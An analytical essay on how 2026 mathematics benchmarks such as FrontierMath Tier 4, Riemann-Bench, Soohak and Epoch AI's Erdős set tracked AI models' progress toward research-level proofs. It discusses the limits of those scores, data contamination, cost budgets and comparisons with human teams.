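The first three rows come from OpenAI's launch page, and the last comes from Epoch AI. The harder tests also rank the models differently. Astra leads on Tier 4 but trails both Claude models by about seven points on Humanity's Last Exam, where most of the questions aren't about mathematics.

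Averaging many benchmarks can hide differences between models in particular fields. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. Astra scores 166 overall, only two points above Fable 5.1's 164. It scores a record 170 in mathematics, but 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scores 167.

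Graded proofs showed open-weight models further behind the leading models than general benchmarks did. In May 2026, Epoch AI put open-weight models about four months behind the leaders across general benchmarks. In First Proof's October test, the system built on the open-weight Kimi K3 solved nothing, and First Proof reports that referees found it generally weaker than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025. That put it about ten months or more behind on research proofs. This is only one system on ten problems, but a gap that large would have been hard to predict from the general benchmarks.

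### Olympiad gold and Riemann-Bench

In April 2026, models from a generation that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored below 10% on Riemann-Bench, a private set of 25 problems. Surge AI, the data vendor that ran many of the Leipzig tests, built the set with Ivy League professors, graduate students and Olympiad medallists with doctorates. The company asked them for problems from their own research, which had often taken them weeks to solve. Two other specialists then solved each problem without seeing the author's solution. Surge AI revised or dropped any problem it found to be ambiguous, wrong or too easy.

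Olympiad problems need little advanced theory and no calculus. Their difficulty often lies in finding one clever idea, which a contestant can do within a few hours. By contrast, a specialist estimated that the sample problem from Riemann-Bench would take 40 to 50 hours. It concerns Hahn series, which resemble infinite polynomials whose exponents can be any real numbers. The solver has to work out which algebraic structures of a certain kind exist, use three conditions to rule out most of them, and count the rest.

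One model replaced the relevant theory with an inapplicable one about "generalized scales". It then invented a classification theorem and a reference for it, and gave the answer 2²⁹⁹, which was wrong by orders of magnitude. *Riemann-Bench* describes this as a recurring pattern but doesn't report how often it happened.

Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with 6% each, and GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 did worst, with 2% each. One problem is worth 4 percentage points, so a problem that one model always solved and another never did could account for the whole gap between best and worst. The ranking therefore means little, even though each model had 100 runs per problem.

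The gap between these scores and the Olympiad results is much too large to be luck. Wrong answer keys are an unlikely explanation, since two people had independently solved every problem. Doing well with elementary tools was therefore a poor guide to how a model would handle specialised theory.

But the comparison was sometimes between different systems. Google's Olympiad gold came from Gemini with Deep Think, an enhanced reasoning mode, while Surge AI tested Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro. The set left out problems that were too easy, so a score of 6% does not mean a model could solve only 6% of research problems.

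Surge AI nevertheless concluded that research-level mathematics "remains beyond current model capabilities". Gemini 3 Pro scored 4% on Riemann-Bench but had scored 19% on FrontierMath's Tier 4, which its makers also called research-level. The label therefore covers a wide range of difficulty. In May, the month after Riemann-Bench appeared, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a famous open problem. None of the seven models in Surge AI's results belongs to the generation that later saturated Tier 4.

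### FrontierMath from 2% to 98%

FrontierMath has the longest record of any expert set in mathematics, but its scores come from different collections of problems:

| Date | Problems | Score | System |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Launch set | Under 2% | Every model tested |
| July 2025 | Tier 4, version 1 | 6.3% (3 of 48) | Best model at the time |
| Late 2025 | Tier 4, version 1 | 19% (9 of 48) | Gemini 3 Pro |
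| Early 2026 | Tier 4, version 1 | 31% (15 of 48) | GPT-5.2 Pro |
| First half of 2026 | Tier 4, version 1 | 48% (23 of 48) | Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician |
| June 2026 | Tier 4, version 2 | 88% (36 of 41) | Claude Fable 5 |
| September 2026 | Tier 4, version 2 | 97.6% (40 of 41) | GPT-6 Astra |

The launch set did not include the harder Tier 4 problems, so the rise from 2% to 6.3% understates progress between those dates. The jump in June 2026 overstates progress, because Epoch AI's corrections had just raised every model's score. Fable 5 scored 53 points higher on version 2 than GPT-5.5 did on version 1, but about 40 of those points came from the new version and a fresh run, and only 13 from a better model.

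The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* compares Fable 5's 88% with a score below 10% for Claude Opus 4.5 in early 2026. Opus 4.5 took the uncorrected test, on which a model that solved every sound problem would have scored about 60%. Anthropic's models improved a great deal in those months, but comparing the two scores overstates the improvement.

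OpenAI's access to many of the solutions does not explain the rise either. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 problems that OpenAI could see (18%) and 10 of the 20 that Epoch AI withheld (50%). If both groups had been equally hard, ten or more of the 15 solved problems would have been in the withheld group by chance only about 2% of the time. The withheld problems were probably easier or had fewer errors. That difference could hide a small advantage from access, but widespread memorisation would have made the score higher on the problems that OpenAI could see.

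### How long a hard set stays hard

Scores on Tier 4 went from 6.3% to saturation in 14 months, and the easier tiers had a similar history. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* estimated how much repeated runs of all the models then available could solve. Eight months later, Fable 5 scored 87% on the easier tiers.

The 70% estimate concerned models older than Fable 5 and was based on the uncorrected problems, so Fable 5 didn't strictly refute it. But anyone who had taken 70% as a lasting limit on AI, or planned on the remaining problems staying out of reach for years, would have been wrong in less than a year. A claim about a limit needs to specify a date, a model and a budget, and even then the limit may be due as much to errors in the test as to errors by the model.

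Writing a replacement set has become harder too. In 2026, a mostly Korean team released Soohak, a set of 439 questions by 64 mathematicians. *SOOHAK* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with some of these contributors about how they wrote the hardest questions. One said that in an earlier project in 2025, contributors could sometimes turn a single specialised paper into a hard problem. As models got better at finding papers, this worked less well, and contributors increasingly had to combine ideas from several.

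Others relied on what they called folklore, meaning facts that specialists could work out from standard results but that nobody had published as a theorem. One question was to find the simplest four-dimensional space of a certain type that a particular three-dimensional shape fits into. Its author thought the answer would be hard to get by combining published results alone, because it needed a stronger, unpublished version of a known proof. Such questions should stay difficult for longer, but only until someone publishes the missing step or a model can work it out.

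Humanity's Last Exam has lasted better than Tier 4. OpenAI's o1 scored 8% on it at its release in early 2025, and the best score on the Astra launch page is 65%. That doesn't make it a better test of reasoning, because its obscure questions and wrong answer keys can keep scores low even after models have learned to reason well.

### Whether a FrontierMath score meant anything

In *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, written in early 2025, a former Olympiad silver medallist who worked at the European AI Office argued that the public could learn very little from a FrontierMath score. He was alarmed when OpenAI announced that o3 had scored 25%, and Elliot Glazer of Epoch AI told him that he was shocked too and expected o3 to "crush the IMO", the International Mathematical Olympiad. But when the medallist tried the smaller o3-mini, for which OpenAI had reported 32%, it couldn't solve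 any recent Olympiad problem that he knew of, and it did worse on Hungarian school competitions than he had in ninth grade.

One of those competition problems asks whether a grasshopper can jump around the positive whole numbers so that it lands on each number exactly once and uses each jump length exactly once. It can. Suppose the smallest number it hasn't visited is 5 and the smallest length it hasn't used is 3. It jumps far beyond any number it has visited, jumps back to 5, jumps out again even further, and then makes a jump of 3. If it goes far enough each time, the long jumps all have new lengths. By repeating this, it eventually lands on every number and uses every length.

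The proof needs an idea but no advanced knowledge and almost no calculation. Five Hungarian students in eighth and ninth grade solved the problem that month, while o3-mini repeatedly failed and even got the yes-or-no answer wrong.

The medallist blamed the answer format. He had helped choose problems for competitions that require numerical answers, and had found it surprisingly difficult to make the problems creative. He suspected that many FrontierMath problems looked hard because they used advanced concepts, but needed few ideas from someone who knew the field. OpenAI's results seemed to support him, since o3-mini solved 28% of the hardest tier then available and 32% overall. If that tier had required much deeper thinking, the model's score on it should have dropped further.

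In Epoch AI's runs, o3-mini did much better on the easiest tier than on the other two, which weakens this part of the argument. The medallist also accepted that the extra reasoning time in OpenAI's runs might explain some of the difference.

More broadly, he argued that a higher score would be just as hard to interpret. A new model that reached 60% might have learned to reason like a researcher, or it might have become more reliable on problems that were easier than they looked. A FrontierMath contributor agreed. He had worked hard to make his own problems impossible to guess, but the set varied a lot in this respect, so it would be difficult to say what even a score of 85% meant. He also thought the grasshopper problem was easy and standard, which made o3-mini's failure another example of how badly experts predict which problems will be hard for a model.

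The argument is about what a score shows about general mathematical ability, so it weakens comparisons between models much less. The medallist himself thought a higher FrontierMath score probably reflected a real advantage. Glazer's expectation about the Olympiad was wrong for the public version of o3-mini, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced gold-medal results with other models in July 2025, only about seven months after o3's score.

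### Human teams against o4-mini

A model's score is easier to interpret when people take the same test. In 2025, Epoch AI invited about 40 people, a mix of specialists and strong mathematics students, to compete in eight teams on 23 FrontierMath problems. They had four and a half hours and could use the internet. The average team solved about 19% of the problems, and OpenAI's o4-mini solved about 22%. Together, the eight teams solved about 35%.

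On 23 problems, the difference between 19% and 22% is less than one problem, so o4-mini was about level with an average team. Whether people or the model won depends on how the teams are scored. Combining the teams gives people eight chances at each problem, so their combined score of 35% should be compared with the share of problems o4-mini could solve at least once in eight runs, rather than with its score from a single run.

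The time limit favoured the model. A team of five had about one person-hour for each problem, while a typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours. The contest was a fair test of what a small group could do in an afternoon, but it showed little about what specialists could do in a week. It did let readers compare the model with a group of people, which a percentage alone had not.

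### Whether the scores foretold research results

FrontierMath was meant to give early notice of AI that could contribute to research, and its scores rose before the main results arrived. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model* linked GPT-5.2 Pro's 31% on Tier 4 in early 2026 to reports that OpenAI's models were becoming useful to mathematicians. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, the January 2026 launch page for Open Problems, forecast that AI would probably soon solve problems that no human had solved.

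AI had then solved only a few such problems, mostly minor ones. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* cites a database by Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven in which 1% to 2% of AI attempts on Erdős problems succeeded. The unit distance result followed in May. Fable 5 reached 88% on Tier 4 in June. On 19 July, Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions and said Fable 5 had found it. The conjecture concerns when a map defined by polynomials can be reversed by another such map.

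Mathematicians' use of AI also rose quickly. Epoch AI found that the share of mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. In 6% of the August preprints, the mathematicians credited AI with a substantial research contribution.

This sequence is only moderate evidence that FrontierMath measures research ability. AI improved on almost every measure during those months, so an unrelated test might also have seemed to predict the proofs. Comparing models on the same date is more convincing. In September, Astra had both the highest Tier 4 score and the only solutions to Erdős problems, though two solutions are weak evidence of a difference between models.

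The scores were more useful for predicting the direction of progress than its speed. A reader could reasonably have inferred from the 31% score in January that models would soon solve some open problems, but not that they would solve dozens of famous ones by the end of the year.

### Questions with no right answer

Standard benchmarks, and most expert ones, assume that every question has an answer. Research often starts with a question that turns out to be badly posed, and a model that answers it anyway can waste weeks of someone's time. Soohak tests for this with a "refusal" set of 99 submitted questions that the organisers rejected from the main set because they had contradictions, missing assumptions or more than one possible answer. A model gets credit on these only if it identifies the flaw.

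For example, suppose a model is asked how many lines there are in a network of seven points with exactly three lines meeting at each. Each line has two ends, so the count would be 7 × 3 ÷ 2, or 10.5, which means no such network exists. A model that rounds to 10 or 11 has done the arithmetic but failed to notice that the network is impossible, and a test that only compares numbers could not give credit to a model that did notice.

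Son and colleagues tested 11 models on the refusal set and on 340 sound, difficult questions. These are the averages over three runs for five of them:

| Model | Difficult questions | Flawed questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 30.4% | 41.4% |
| GPT-5 | 26.4% | 43.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10.4% | 26.6% |
| GLM-5 (open-weight) | 9.6% | 49.5% |
| Qwen3-235B (open-weight) | 8.0% | 2.7% |

No model scored above 50% on the flawed questions. GLM-5 did best on them but was among the weakest at solving sound questions, so noticing a flaw seems to be partly a separate skill from solving problems. Models also noticed flaws inconsistently. GLM-5 found the flaw in at least one of its three runs on 74% of the questions, and GPT-5 did so on 62%. A user who asks once would often get a confident answer from a model that could have spotted the flaw.

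The refusal score should be read alongside the other column, because a model that called every question flawed would score 100%. A better test would mix flawed questions with nearly identical sound ones and count false objections as well as missed flaws. All the models tested came out between summer 2025 and early 2026, so the results don't show whether newer models accept flawed questions as often.

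The organisers also collected answers from five teams totalling 25 people, who ranged from students with Olympiad honours to researchers with doctorates. Together they solved 51% of a sample of 79 questions, which, as in Epoch AI's contest, is higher than a typical team's score.

Two open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, scored low on the difficult questions partly because Son and colleagues had used them in the failure filter for most of those questions. The flawed questions came from rejected submissions instead, and on those gpt-oss-120b was second only to GLM-5.

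### Open problems with a program to check them

By the start of 2026, models were solving final-answer problems so quickly that Epoch AI turned to questions whose answers nobody knew. An editorial board of three mathematicians, Thomas Bloom, Daniel Litt and Dan Romik, sorted its Open Problems by how important a solution would be. A "moderately interesting" problem is at least ten years old, and at least two independent teams have tried and failed to solve it. A solution in the top category, "breakthrough", would interest the typical mathematician in any field and might be one of the year's best results.

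These labels show how significant a solution is, which a percentage on Tier 4 does not. A model that solves a problem in the second tier, "solid result", has done something that would please a strong researcher in that area. Epoch AI runs each major new model four times on the collection of about 50 problems. It does not publish a percentage score, because it removes each problem once someone has solved it.

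To avoid having people read proofs, Epoch AI chose problems that ask for an object that is hard to find but easy to check, such as a whole-number solution to an equation. This excludes most of mathematics, where the usual goal is to prove that something is always true. Epoch AI acknowledges that models may be especially good at this kind of problem. It also estimates that 10% to 40% of the problems have no solution of the required form. A model will fail those however good it is, so a low success rate doesn't necessarily mean the model is weak.

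Epoch AI removed two problems in July 2026 because their checking programs might not have accepted a correct solution. It sells access to the programs to anyone, but by that month only OpenAI had bought it. OpenAI can therefore test its models privately and learn immediately when they succeed. Unlike an answer key, the programs don't contain the solutions, so a model still has to find something nobody knew in order to succeed.

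AI solved its first problem from the collection in March 2026. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* identifies it as a conjecture from a 2019 paper by Will Brian and Paul Larson, who had tried several times to settle it. Brian, who had rated the problem moderately interesting, planned to publish the solution. By September, people and models were working together so closely that Epoch AI's *Open Problems* needed a new label, "human + AI", for solutions where someone actively directed the model but would probably not have succeeded without it.

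### The Erdős problems at $300 each

FrontierMath Erdős covers more of mathematics by accepting any proof or disproof in Lean. Bloom chose only problems whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. A model may try each problem only once, and it has to finish within 72 hours and spend no more than $300. The model has no internet access but can search an offline library of 476,000 papers.

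The design answers Terence Tao's objections to earlier announcements of AI proofs. Companies reported successes but not failures, often left out the cost, and did not make clear how much mathematicians had helped. Epoch AI compares these announcements to a numerator without a denominator. With a fixed list and budget, anyone can see what share of the problems a model solved.

After GPT-6 Astra had solved two problems under these rules, Epoch AI gave it more attempts with larger budgets and varied setups, which did not count towards its score. It solved five problems in all:

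| Erdős problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1 is about sets of whole numbers in which no two different selections add up to the same total. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} is an example, and so is {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set of *n* numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra proved that there is no such fraction.

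Astra solved the two problems in its official score in all ten attempts, so those results were not luck. The three other problems it solved each cost more than $300, so they were over budget and did not count toward the score. Astra failed in all 172 attempts at the remaining 63 problems. At least on this list, spending more money helped with a few problems but not the rest.

The whole exercise cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each problem solved, although no successful attempt cost more than $1,384. Most of the money went on finding out which problems Astra couldn't solve. A company that announces only its successes and what they cost can therefore make AI research look far cheaper than it is.

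The score also depends on writing proofs in Lean. djbinder estimated that finding a solution to an open problem cost an average of $110 in computing, based on nine cases, and that writing a solution in Lean cost an average of $940, based on 49. These estimates are rough, and a few very long proofs raise the averages, but they suggest that $300 would often be enough to find a solution but not to write it in Lean. Epoch AI therefore warns that its scores may substantially understate a model's mathematical ability.

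### The proofs of autumn 2026

By 29 October, eight weeks after the launch, people and AI had solved 17 of the 68 Erdős problems, or 25%. According to Epoch AI, many of the solutions came from results OpenAI released on 6 October. OpenAI had used a stronger internal model than Astra, without Epoch AI's budget limit. The 3% score accurately measured what Astra could do under fixed conditions, but it was a poor predictor of how long the problems would remain open.

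The release partly filled in the missing count of attempted problems. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372, or 9%. OpenAI counted 63% of these as fully solved, which would be about 6% of the original list. Those with a complete Lean proof make up about 4%. An earlier announcement had implied a success rate of 45%, so the estimate depends heavily on the size of the full list. OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the results, which leaves Tao's question about human help mostly unanswered.

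Another difficulty is that a problem believed to be open may already have been solved. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. The solutions were already in the literature, but the problems were so obscure that few people had noticed. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that OpenAI announced another ten results in August 2026, produced by Astra and accompanied by Lean proofs. A Lean proof can show that a result is correct but not that it is new.

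djbinder avoided relying on a company's list by ranking open problems according to how often mathematicians mention them in the titles and abstracts of papers. The table compares the share resolved since May 2026, almost all by AI or with its help, with the historical rate:

| Rank by mentions | Resolved since May 2026 | Share | Usual rate, 1975–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 50% | 1.0% a year |
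| 11–30 | 4 | 20% | 1.0% a year |
| 31–100 | 23 | 33% | 1.1% a year |
| 101–300 | 63 | 32% | 1.3% a year |

Nearly a third of the 300 most-discussed problems were solved in about six months, which would normally have taken more than 25 years. The rate varied little with a problem's fame, except among the top ten, where luck or extra effort may have helped. Explicit counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the results by people over the previous decade, so most of the AI results were not lucky finds of a single counterexample.

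This is much stronger evidence of research ability than any score on a final-answer test, because nobody could have supplied the answers. It is weaker evidence for comparing models, because companies don't report how many times they tried each problem and they spent very different amounts. djbinder estimates that the computing for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof cost about $2.7 million, some 25,000 times the average for the nine more ordinary solutions.

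The two kinds of evidence can differ widely, as they did before the Riemann hypothesis was proved. The hypothesis, which had been open since 1859, concerns the zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are distributed. On 1 September, Epoch AI reported that Claude Fable 5.1 had solved none of the 68 Erdős problems. On 20 November, Alpöge posted his proof of the hypothesis, which he had found with Claude models that Anthropic had not released. He had stronger models, expert knowledge and no $300 limit. Epoch AI's result was for one public model working alone on a small budget, and it gave no indication of what Anthropic's researchers would do 11 weeks later.

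A solved problem is of little use for testing the next model, which may be trained on the proof. Epoch AI therefore plans to compare future models only on the Erdős problems that were still unsolved when the models' training data ended. For a model trained on data up to the end of October, at most 51 of the original 68 remain.
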